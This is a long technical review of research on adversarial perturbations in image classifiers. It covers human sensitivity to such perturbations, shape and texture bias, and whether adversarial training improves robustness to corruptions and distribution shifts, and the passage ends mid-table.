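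None of the images were small perturbations like the one that makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The 48 images were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network labels as a familiar object such as a bagel, and another experiment used patterns that look like television static. The remaining experiments used visibly altered pictures of real things: handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a misleading surface texture. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in the altered panda. They added that this might be due to the limits of eyes and screens, in which case we can learn little from people's indifference to such changes about how they recognise objects.

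Their usual measure may also make the agreement look stronger than it is. For most experiments they reported the share of participants who beat chance, not the average rate of agreement. When people had to choose among all 48 labels, 88% beat chance, but chance was one image in 48, so a participant only had to match the network on two. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that the agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. It fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of images and of possible answers. They attribute what remained to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. For example, a person might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob even if the network was responding to something else.

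### Perturbations that sway people

Asking people what they see in an altered picture is a better test than asking them to predict a machine. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. Their set-ups differed greatly:

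| Study | Participants | Viewing time | Size of the change | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63 or 71 milliseconds | 32 steps out of 255 per value | Choose between two similar classes |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | 389 to 396 in each of three main experiments | Unlimited | 2 to 16 steps per value | Choose which of two altered copies looks more like a given class |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 | 200 milliseconds | L2 norm of up to 30, or about 20 steps per value if spread evenly | Choose among nine kinds of animal |

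Elsayed and colleagues added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blurring in the human eye, then designed each perturbation to fool all ten at once. They perturbed images of cats towards "dog" and images of dogs towards "cat", and did the same with spiders and snakes and with broccoli and cabbage. They showed high-contrast patterns after each image to cut short further visual processing. As a control, they added the same perturbation upside down, which kept its strength but almost never fooled a network.

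People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than when it was upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues, who seem to have reanalysed the same data, put the difference in error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points. In another condition, with changes of 40 steps, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as calling an aeroplane either a cat or a dog. They chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than degrade the image.

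The experiment's conditions made it easy for small effects to appear. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) point out in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that people were right only about 75% of the time to begin with, that the two classes were always similar, and that much of each image fell outside the sharp centre of vision. Elsayed and colleagues themselves say that the perturbations generally did not fool people who had unlimited time.

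Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and made the perturbations much smaller. In one experiment, participants saw two nearly identical copies of a photograph, such as one of an omelette. The researchers had perturbed one copy towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. Neither copy looks like a cat, so even a very faint influence could affect the choice. Across three experiments with different comparisons, people's choices matched the networks' outputs an average of roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

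The effect grew with the size of the perturbation and was measurable even at two steps per value. At that size, people's choices in the omelette-style experiment agreed with the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations.

These results rule out the strictest version of claim 2, that the patterns have no effect on people. They are much weaker evidence that people rely on the patterns. A signal that changes two choices in a hundred when the two pictures are otherwise almost the same will rarely determine what someone sees in an ordinary photograph. Participants made few errors when classifying single images with changes of 16 steps.

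The perturbations that influence people may also be atypical. Veerabadran and colleagues attacked several networks at once, which favours patterns that many networks share. In a further experiment, 396 people compared perturbations from a convolutional network, which builds its analysis from small neighbourhoods of the image, with perturbations from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of the image directly. People more often chose the self-attention version as closer to the target class. Those perturbations more closely followed the edges in the picture, which people are known to use.

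### Perturbations made with a robust model

Gaziv and colleagues compared perturbations from a standard ResNet-50 with those from adversarially trained versions of the same network. With an L2 norm of 30, the standard network's perturbations barely changed people's answers. With perturbations from a network trained with an L2 budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Gaziv and colleagues conclude that human perception has "wormholes", short routes from almost any picture to a very different category.

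These routes are short by some comparisons but not others. A norm of 30 is small beside the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130, and random noise of that strength doesn't stop people recognising objects. But it is about two and a half times the largest L2 norm that an attacker can reach at 8/255, and standard networks fail at much smaller norms. The effect also changed little across viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. This may be because the perturbation added visible parts of a new animal, in which case the participants' new answer is hardly a mistake.

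The more telling result for claim 2 is that people hardly responded to the standard network's perturbations, although they responded strongly to perturbations of the same norm from a model that had learned to ignore non-robust features. This doesn't contradict Veerabadran and colleagues, because a choice among nine animals is not sensitive enough to detect a shift of two percentage points.

Wichmann and Geirhos argue that nobody has yet found an adversarial example for people in the sense used for networks. This would require a tiny perturbation that makes people assign an arbitrary picture to an arbitrary other class, even when the original picture is neither ambiguous nor hard to recognise. Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no one can make people see a crocodile in a photograph of bananas by changing each pixel value by at most 1% of its range, or about 2.5 steps on a 0–255 scale. Changes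 this small can cause a standard ResNet-50 to make that error. Wichmann and Geirhos propose testing the conjecture by showing people the altered picture at the centre of view for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds and asking them to choose between "banana" and "crocodile".

The experiments so far haven't refuted the conjecture. At the image size that Gaziv and colleagues used, a change of 1% in every value has an L2 norm of 3.9. In their experiments, the norm had to reach about 9 before people chose the target even 10% of the time. The perturbations of two steps in Veerabadran and colleagues' study were small enough, but they only made people slightly more likely to pick one of two omelette pictures as more like a cat, which doesn't show that anyone saw a cat. However, researchers can't compute gradients for a human brain, and a network also looks stable when they search for perturbations without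 using its gradient. Wichmann and Geirhos accept that, strictly speaking, we don't know whether the conjecture is true.

### Recognisable content inside perturbations

A perturbation from a single network usually looks like noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, suspected that the noise hides meaningful features. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs, they attacked 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph for each, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations. Averaging cancelled most of the noise and revealed a shape, such as the outline of a frog or a shark. They then showed the averaged perturbations, without the photographs, to groups of twelve people. Given a list of 20 classes, people picked the right one 80.7% of the time on average, compared with 5% for guessing.

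The shape people recognised was nearly always the object already in the photograph. This isn't surprising, because the attacks only had to make the network wrong. One way to do that with a picture of a frog is to add a faint negative of the frog, which lowers the contrast of the features that identify it. Adding only the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline, at about five steps per value, cut the average accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%. Adding only the part outside the outline cut it to between 60.6% and 69.0%. But the part inside also includes any faint texture on the object, such as on the frog's skin, so the shape people recognised may not have caused the larger drop.

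Claim 2 depends more on attacks that target a particular wrong class, because these have to add something to the image. For these attacks, the averaging worked only between closely related classes. A hen perturbed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest, and a Siamese cat perturbed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stripes. Between unrelated classes, such as a car and a snake, the networks' changes differed so much that they tended to cancel out. Menn and colleagues suggest that recognisable content partly explains why networks could learn from Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled images. This is plausible for cats labelled "deer" but less so for cars labelled "bird".

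A network might also pick up a fragile part of something people do use. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, give the example of the texture of a dog's nose, a non-robust feature that wouldn't look like part of a dog out of context. But the texture occurs in photographs because dogs have noses, not because of an accident in how people collected the data.

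To test whether networks learn such fragments, they combined two of Ilyas and colleagues' methods. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images relabelled by a fixed rule, then tested it on images filtered through a robust model. If the network's fragile patterns were unrelated to robust ones, it should have scored below the 10% expected from guessing, because training on these labels makes a network link robust features to the wrong classes. It scored 11.1% to 14.3% when the filtering models were trained with L2 budgets from 1/16 to 1. A network trained on randomly relabelled images scored 21.4% to 23.4%, although leaked robust features could account for part of that.

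The margin in the stricter test is small, but Springer and colleagues treat it as a lower limit because the misleading robust features lowered the score. Their result also fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that images filtered through a robust model still contain faint patterns that ordinary training picks up.

If this is right, robust and non-robust features are not two separate kinds of thing, one meaningful and the other meaningless. Someone who recognises a dog by its face may well use the texture of the nose without depending on it, like the birdwatcher who uses faint barring on a wing. People and networks would then differ less in which patterns they use than in how much they depend on each one. Springer and colleagues' experiment can't show how many non-robust features are fragments of this sort, and it involved no human participants, so the idea that people use the same fragments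 is still an inference.

### Shape and texture

People and classifiers also respond differently to changes that are easy to see. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues made images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. As Wichmann and Geirhos recount, people who saw the images for 200 milliseconds classified them almost exclusively by shape. Networks trained on ImageNet favoured texture in 57.1% to 82.8% of cases, depending on their design. People can easily see the elephant skin, so the difference is in what people and networks rely on, not in what they can detect. However, this is not direct evidence about non-robust features, because changing each pixel value by a few steps can't give a cat the texture of an elephant.

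Two later studies question how large the difference is. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the conflict images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage when networks classify them. The earlier participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. Their 20 human participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds.

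A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed away, but only 28% when images were cut into a six-by-six grid and the tiles were shuffled, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. On the shuffled images, people kept 76% of their accuracy, a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer design, kept 65%. Shuffling also creates false edges that may be absent from a network's training data, so part of the drop could occur because the images are unfamiliar rather than because shape is lost.

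Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people often can't tell what the texture in a conflict image is meant to be. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People's apparent preference for shape may therefore be partly because the shapes were easier to recognise. The usual score for shape preference is also a ratio, so a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

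Recent models are closer to people, but how close depends on the test. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still reports a texture bias in traditional convolutional networks and a strong shape bias in people. It also finds that generative models, which learn to model the images as well as their labels, lean towards shape. According to *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard vision networks mostly follow texture, but training with language shifts them markedly towards shape. Both studies used conflict images, so Kim and colleagues' objections may apply to them too. Burgert and colleagues found that models trained on overhead images relied more on texture than models trained on everyday photographs, which matters for anyone testing aerial systems.

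### Whether robust models match people better

If non-robust features were the main difference between people and classifiers, removing them should make a classifier's judgements much more like people's. Gaziv and colleagues' results give this some support, because people responded to robust models' perturbations, although they typically needed perturbations about twice as strong as a robust network did. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more severely in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust ImageNet models confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures from four models. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

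The four models matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures that targeted them, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time. The models' average had to be about 50%, because whenever two models disagree and a person picks one of their labels, exactly one of the models matches that person. A single model could still have scored well above that average, and Reznik and colleagues calculated that one that categorised pictures as people do would have scored over 85%.

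Their results for 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the pictures, are easier to interpret. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The models agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they had not converged on a shared way of classifying the pictures, whether human-like or not. Reznik and colleagues note that adversarial training controls a model's answers only close to natural photographs and does not directly specify where category boundaries should lie elsewhere.

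The study had no standard models for comparison, so it can't show that adversarial training fails to help. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment on small images in which people tended to side with a robust model when it disagreed with a standard one. Together with Gaziv and colleagues' results, this suggests that robust models are closer to people than standard ones but still far from matching them.

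Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. This is weak evidence, because all 17 came from the top of a robustness ranking and may have varied too little to reveal a trend. The choice of norm may matter more, although neither L-infinity nor L2 was designed around the features people use to recognise objects. All the models in the study were robust to L-infinity perturbations, and Gaziv and colleagues found that models trained with that norm were much worse at steering people's answers than models trained with L2.

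## Whether training against tiny perturbations helps with other changes

Adversarial training can test claim 3. If blur, haze or a change of place causes mistakes because a network relies on non-robust features, a network trained to rely less on those features should make fewer mistakes under those changes. The published results conflict, partly because some comparisons are unfair and partly because adversarial training can make a network rely more on other features that also fail in the field.

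### What a fair comparison needs

The standard and robust networks should have the same architecture and training data, and researchers should tune both with similar effort. They should also tune the perturbation budget used in training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different L-infinity budgets. The standard network scored 74.6% under the fifteen common corruptions. Training at a budget of 1/255 raised this to 82.7%, but training at the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%. Anyone who tried only the usual budget would have concluded that adversarial training doesn't help. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also reports that smaller budgets work better across all kinds of corruption.

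This fits poorly with claim 3, since a larger budget should suppress more non-robust features and help more. Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of ordinary accuracy, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted pictures. That is plausible, but the network most resistant to attack is still a poor choice for corrupted pictures.

A fair comparison also needs a control trained with ordinary augmentation, meaning random edits to the training pictures such as added noise or changed contrast. Adversarial training shows a network many altered copies of each picture, and other alterations might help just as much. The control also needs careful tuning, because small details can change which method scores higher. When Kireev and colleagues added random noise to every training picture, the network scored 80.5% on corrupted pictures, below the 83.4% of their best adversarially trained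 network. The noise-trained network had adapted to one strength of noise, and its loss was higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Leaving half of the pictures in each batch unaltered raised its score to 85.0%, above that of the adversarially trained network.

Noise training has an advantage in this test because some of the corruptions are noise. Of the methods compared, only adversarial training improved average accuracy on all four types of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital defects), although accuracy fell on fog and low contrast. On ImageNet-100, which has larger photographs from 100 classes, even after a search for the best perturbation budget, the best adversarially trained network scored 48.4% under corruptions, compared with 47.5% for the standard network.

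Some papers don't include a standard network or one trained with data augmentation as a control. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared fifteen versions of adversarial training on the most severe CIFAR-10 corruptions. With a ResNet-18, the paper's best version scored 77.76% and plain adversarial training scored 75.20%. These results may help a developer choose among the fifteen, but without those controls we can't tell whether any of them helps.

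### Medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues provide the best-matched evidence for claim 3 in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They used the same network design on five sets of medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, ultrasound and CT scans. For each set, one network had standard training, one had adversarial training at 4/255, and one was trained by repeating Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment with random new labels. They tuned the learning rate and other settings for all three, and gave the standard network the same modern training aids as the robust one.

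The networks trained on relabelled images scored well above chance on ordinary test images. They scored 59.24% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue slides with nine classes, where guessing would score 11%, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes, where guessing would score 50%. Mouton and colleagues attribute this entirely to non-robust features. But random new labels let some robust features leak into the training set, and they didn't run the fixed-rule version that rules out this explanation.

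They then tested all the networks on copies of the test images with noise, blur, compression, altered contrast and other synthetic defects. The table covers the two sets for which they report the main figures in full. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class, so rare diagnoses count as much as common ones.

| Data set | Training | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Attack at 4/255 |
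|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 10 to 12 points and raised it on corrupted ones by 21 to 33 points. OctMNIST has four classes, so the standard network's 27.72% is barely better than guessing. Because the robust networks did worse on ordinary images, their advantage on corrupted ones can't come from being better classifiers overall.

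The relabelled networks provide a more direct test. If corruptions work by breaking non-robust features, a network that has learned little else should fail on corrupted images. On four of the five sets, the relabelled networks' accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

PneumoniaMNIST was the exception. Its relabelled network still did well on corrupted images, and its robust network was not the best of the three. Both results make sense if the non-robust features in these X-rays survive the corruptions, since suppressing them would then bring little benefit. But the standard PneumoniaMNIST network did just as badly under attack as the other four standard networks, so a tester could not have used attacks to predict which of the five would also fail on corrupted images.

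Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that all the changes were synthetic, the images were only 32 pixels square, and every network had the same convolutional design. They also had no control trained on augmented images, and they say including one could shrink the gap.

*Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) included the missing control. It compared seven kinds of training on X-rays, mammograms and ultrasound, among them adversarial training alone, contrast edits alone and AugMix, which blends several random edits of a picture. The paper's own combination of adversarial training and AugMix resisted attacks better than the alternatives and improved results under changed contrast. The comparison is limited evidence about claim 3 because the augmented networks were trained on contrast changes like those in the test,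 and because the researchers tuned the main training settings for the standard network and then reused them for all the others.

### Bird recordings from new places

Tests with synthetic corruptions don't show whether adversarial training helps when the data come from a different source. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) tested this with networks that classify bird sounds from spectrograms, which are pictures of how the pitches in a recording change over time. Most of the training recordings were clear recordings of a single bird, made by someone aiming a microphone at it. The test recordings came from fixed microphones at seven sites and included overlapping songs and background noise.

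The ordinary training already included strong augmentation, such as mixing in background noise and masking parts of the spectrogram, so this study has the control that Mouton and colleagues lacked. The measure was mean average precision, which equals 1 when a network ranks every clip containing a species above every clip without it. Adversarial training raised the average score across the seven sites from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network design and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another.

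The gain varied a lot by site. In the Amazon, the two designs gained 0.06 and 0.07, while in Hawaii one lost 0.01 and the other did not change. Heinrich and colleagues report that sites whose recordings differed more from the training data tended to gain more. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the more successful form of adversarial training and 0.75 for a second form. With only seven sites, neither correlation is clearly distinguishable from chance.

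The study is good evidence that adversarial training can help with a real shift. It is much weaker evidence that the training helped by suppressing non-robust features, because the trained networks were still very fragile. Heinrich and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.1, but an attack at half that budget reduced every network's robustness score to below 0.01, on a scale where 1 means no loss, so the networks probably still relied on many non-robust features.

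Most of the gain also appeared with very little perturbation. On an eighth site, which Heinrich and colleagues used to choose the budget, precision for one design rose from 0.47 to 0.53 at a budget of 0.001, and only to 0.56 at a budget a hundred times larger. Their method also perturbs the network's weights during training, which favours solutions that stay accurate when the weights shift slightly. Crawford and colleagues found that a similar technique left networks nearly as easy to fool. The perturbed weights could account for much of the improvement, and a run with perturbed weights but unperturbed recordings would have shown whether they did.

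### Why adversarial training can favour the background

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can make some natural changes more harmful. Their mathematical model predicts a number y from a weighted sum of features. Core features determine y, apart from noise. Spurious features have no effect on y but are correlated with core features in the training data, the way a background can be correlated with an object.

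Let θ be the list of weights and σ² the average squared error on ordinary data. Moayeri and colleagues prove that the average squared error under the worst perturbation is

$$L=c_2\,\sigma^2+\big(c_1\,\sigma+\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

where c₁ is about 0.80 and c₂ about 0.36. The last term is the attacker's contribution. It is the budget times a norm of the weights, and the attacker's own norm determines which norm of the weights counts. Standard training minimises σ alone and puts all the weight on the core features. Adversarial training also has to keep the norm of the weights small, and it will accept some extra ordinary error in exchange.

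Suppose one core feature and three spurious ones all follow y almost perfectly in the training data. A network could put a weight of 1 on the core feature, or a weight of 0.25 on each of the four. The two give nearly the same predictions on ordinary data, but not always the same exposure to attack:

| Attacker's limit | Norm of the weights that counts | Core feature only | Spread over all four |
|---|---|---|---|
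| L1 (total of all changes) | Largest weight | 1 | 0.25 |
| L2 | Square root of the summed squares | 1 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

Training against an L1 or L2 attacker makes a model use spurious features too, because spreading weight across more features forces the attacker to divide its perturbation budget among them. Spreading the weight doesn't help against an L-infinity attacker, which can change every feature by the full amount.

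The L-infinity result changes if the spurious features vary over a wider range than the core ones. If a background feature varies three times as widely, a weight a third as large has the same effect on the prediction, and an attacker's perturbation of that feature changes the prediction only a third as much. Adversarial training then shifts weight to the background under L-infinity as well. Such a background feature is both spurious and robust. Adversarial training removes features that are easy to perturb and keeps those that are hard to perturb, whether or not they belong to the object.

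Moayeri and colleagues note that the model keeps core and spurious features completely separate, although the two can overlap in a photograph, for example in an object's colour. The model is also linear, so whether real networks behave the same way has to be tested.

### Tests on real networks

Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained ResNets with standard networks of the same two architectures, all trained on ImageNet. Half of the adversarially trained networks were trained against perturbations bounded in L2 norm, and half against perturbations bounded in L-infinity norm.

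Two of the tests change backgrounds artificially. ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of any class, and the drop in accuracy between the two shows how much a network depends on the background. Waterbirds pastes birds onto land or water scenes. In its training set, 95% of the birds appear on the background one would expect, and the test compares accuracy on matched and mismatched pictures. For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, so that the other layers kept their robustness.

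| Test | L2-trained networks with a larger drop than the standard network | L-infinity-trained networks with a larger drop |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when random backgrounds replaced same-class ones, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. The L-infinity results are split almost evenly, though, and some L-infinity training seemed to reduce a wider ResNet-50's reliance on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain this reduction. The harm is therefore well supported for L2 training but uncertain for L-infinity training, which is more common in robustness research.

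They also compared two tests that don't involve pasted objects. ImageNet-C applies common corruptions to ImageNet photographs, leaving each object in its usual surroundings. ObjectNet consists of new photographs of household objects taken in people's homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Accuracy on ImageNet-C was a roughly constant fraction of ordinary accuracy for all the networks, so adversarial training brought no benefit beyond what ordinary accuracy would predict. On ObjectNet, the fraction was lower for the robust networks.

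Moayeri and colleagues conclude that adversarial training hurts only when a change breaks a spurious correlation. ObjectNet is imperfect evidence for this because a chair photographed from below in an unusual place differs in both appearance and setting. It may also be wrong to expect all networks to lose the same fraction of their accuracy on ObjectNet. If less accurate networks generally lose a larger fraction, the robust ones might do so merely because they are less accurate. Comparisons across large collections of models can check this.

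A further experiment found an effect in the opposite direction, with a feature unrelated to the object directly raising accuracy under attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that most from five classes were redder and most from the other five were greener. They trained networks on these pictures in the standard way, then attacked the networks on test pictures with the same tints. The more reliable the tint was as a clue to the class, the higher the accuracy under attack. The tint raised one colour channel by a quarter of its range, about 64 steps out of 255, which is far more than a small perturbation can undo.

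But backgrounds are not always hard to perturb. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a similar relabelling experiment with Waterbirds pictures. The networks trained on the relabelled pictures focused heavily on the backgrounds, so the perturbations must have carried some information about them. A network may be able to recognise a forest both by its broad green area, which survives a small perturbation, and by its fine leaf texture, which does not. Adversarial training would discourage the network from using the texture and might make it use the green more.

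### When the trade-off disappears

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) show that the side effect depends on the data. They study a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature. Each feature forms two bell-shaped clouds of points, and its separability is the distance between the clouds relative to their spread. The other important quantity is bias strength, the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label.

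Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the classifier does. Wang, Pan and Wang instead fit a classifier to ordinary data, perturb the data once to attack that classifier, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They derive an equation for the weight that the best second classifier gives the spurious feature, and a formula for that classifier's accuracy on each combination of core and spurious feature. They then solve the equations for a range of separabilities and bias strengths, and compare the two classifiers on test data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. They don't prove a general rule about when perturbations help.

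When the bias is severe and the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core one, training against either L2 or L-infinity perturbations lowers accuracy on the shifted data. L-infinity training raises accuracy across a wide range of separabilities when the bias is moderate, and it can also do so under severe bias if the core feature is easier to separate. L2 training does not consistently help. This might help explain why Moayeri and colleagues got such mixed results for L-infinity training, although nobody has measured separability in those networks.

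Wang, Pan and Wang checked the results on two-dimensional artificial data, where ordinary adversarial training followed the same pattern as the two-stage version. Their main calculations use a perturbation budget of only 0.01, while the cloud centres are 0.5 to 3 units from zero, so larger budgets could have different effects. They also say that separability is hard to measure in real data, which makes the result difficult to use. A developer can often count the training photographs that show a truck on a road, but has no simple way to find out whether a network can separate roads from fields more easily than trucks from tanks.

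### A vehicle classifier that has learned terrain

An invented example shows how training against tiny perturbations can help with one change and hurt with another. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish tanks from trucks in aerial photographs. In the training photographs, 95% of the tanks are on open ground and 95% of the trucks are on roads. The classifier measures two things in each photograph, shape and terrain. Shape averages 1 for tanks and −1 for trucks, and terrain averages 3 for open ground and −3 for roads. Both vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5.

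An attacker can move either reading by up to 0.8. Sensor grain doubles the standard deviation of both readings. In a new region, either vehicle is equally likely to be on a road or on open ground. A classifier that uses only one of the readings would then have these accuracies:

| Reading used | Ordinary photographs | Under attack | Sensor grain | New region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 97.7% | 65.5% | 84.1% | 97.7% |
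| Terrain | 95.0% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 50.0% |

If the developer had to choose one reading, standard training would favour shape and adversarial training would favour terrain. Terrain is also the better choice for grainy pictures, so adversarial training would seem to make the classifier more reliable in a test on synthetic corruptions. In the new region, the same classifier would do no better than chance. A real network would combine the two readings, so the differences would be smaller. But Wang, Pan and Wang found that adversarial training did harm under both norms in this case, where the bias is severe and the spurious feature is easier to separate than the core one.

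The experiments on real networks mostly fit this pattern. Adversarial training tends to help when a change degrades fine detail but leaves the usual surroundings in place, as grain and many kinds of blur do. Fog and low contrast are exceptions among the corruptions. The benefit is large on small images and slight on ImageNet photographs. Adversarial training tends to hurt when objects appear against unfamiliar backgrounds, at least with L2 training. The bird recordings show that it can also help with some real changes of place and equipment. Claim 3 therefore holds for some corruptions and fails for changes that alter large, visible cues.

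A developer who suspects that a vehicle classifier depends on terrain can test it without an attack by photographing tanks on roads and trucks in fields. Small perturbations may still help to find the problem in the existing training photographs. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applied a fixed perturbation to a trained network's own training pictures. Predictions changed far more often for pictures that broke a spurious correlation than for pictures that fitted it, so in the vehicle example, predictions would change more often for tanks on roads. Kumar used these changes to rebalance the Waterbirds training set, which raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% achieved with labels identifying each group.

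## Surveys of many models under natural shift

Each comparison so far has involved a few networks that researchers trained for the purpose. Testers more often choose among finished models that differ in design, training data and goal. If fragility to tiny perturbations is a sign of general brittleness, the models that best resist such perturbations should also lose the least accuracy on photographs from a new source. Surveys of hundreds of models have tested this, and the results depend heavily on the kind of shift.

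### Why ordinary accuracy gets in the way

Models that are more accurate on ordinary test images are nearly always more accurate on shifted ones too. A larger network will therefore seem more robust to images from a new source just because it is more accurate on ordinary images, while adversarial training will make a network seem less robust because it lowers that accuracy.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% accuracy on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5.

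To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues fit a baseline β to standard models. For any ordinary accuracy x, β(x) is the accuracy under shift that a standard model would typically have. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this baseline:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on ordinary images and acc₂ is accuracy on shifted ones. Suppose, for illustration, that standard models with 90% ordinary accuracy typically score 76% under the shift, and those with 80% typically score 62%. The 90% model, which scores 76% under the shift, then has an effective robustness of 0, and the 80% model, which scores 75%, has an effective robustness of +13 points. A different baseline would change both numbers, but the 80% model has the higher effective robustness whenever the baseline rises by more than one point between 80% and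 90% ordinary accuracy.

The actual baselines are straight lines when each accuracy p is replaced with log(p/(1−p)). This scale stretches differences near 100%, because going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% reduces it by only 2%.

High effective robustness doesn't make a model worth using. If a developer had made the 80% model by adversarially training the 90% one, users in the new conditions would get 75% accuracy instead of 76%. Taori and colleagues therefore also define relative robustness, which compares a modified model f′ with the model f that it came from:

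$$\tau(f')=\text{acc}_2(f')-\text{acc}_2(f)$$

Substituting the definition of effective robustness gives

$$\tau(f')=\big[\rho(f')-\rho(f)\big]-\big[\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f'))\big]$$

Relative robustness is the gain in effective robustness minus the drop in accuracy under the shift that would normally accompany the loss of ordinary accuracy. In the example, that is 13 − 14, or −1. Effective robustness is the better measure for claim 3 because it shows whether resisting tiny perturbations brings some separate protection against natural change. Relative robustness matters more to someone deciding which version of a model to deploy.

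### New photographs of the same kinds of object

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Their main natural shift was ImageNetV2, a new test set whose makers repeated ImageNet's original collection process. They also used ObjectNet, which has photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions, and single frames from two sets of videos.

They then set aside the 78 standard models and asked whether the rest had more effective robustness if they coped better with small attacks. The attacks had L-infinity budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and L2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.5. The table gives the correlations, which would be 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none, alongside those for common corruptions:

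| Source of effective robustness | Correlation with robustness to attacks | Correlation with robustness to corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | −0.05 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | −0.26 | −0.01 |
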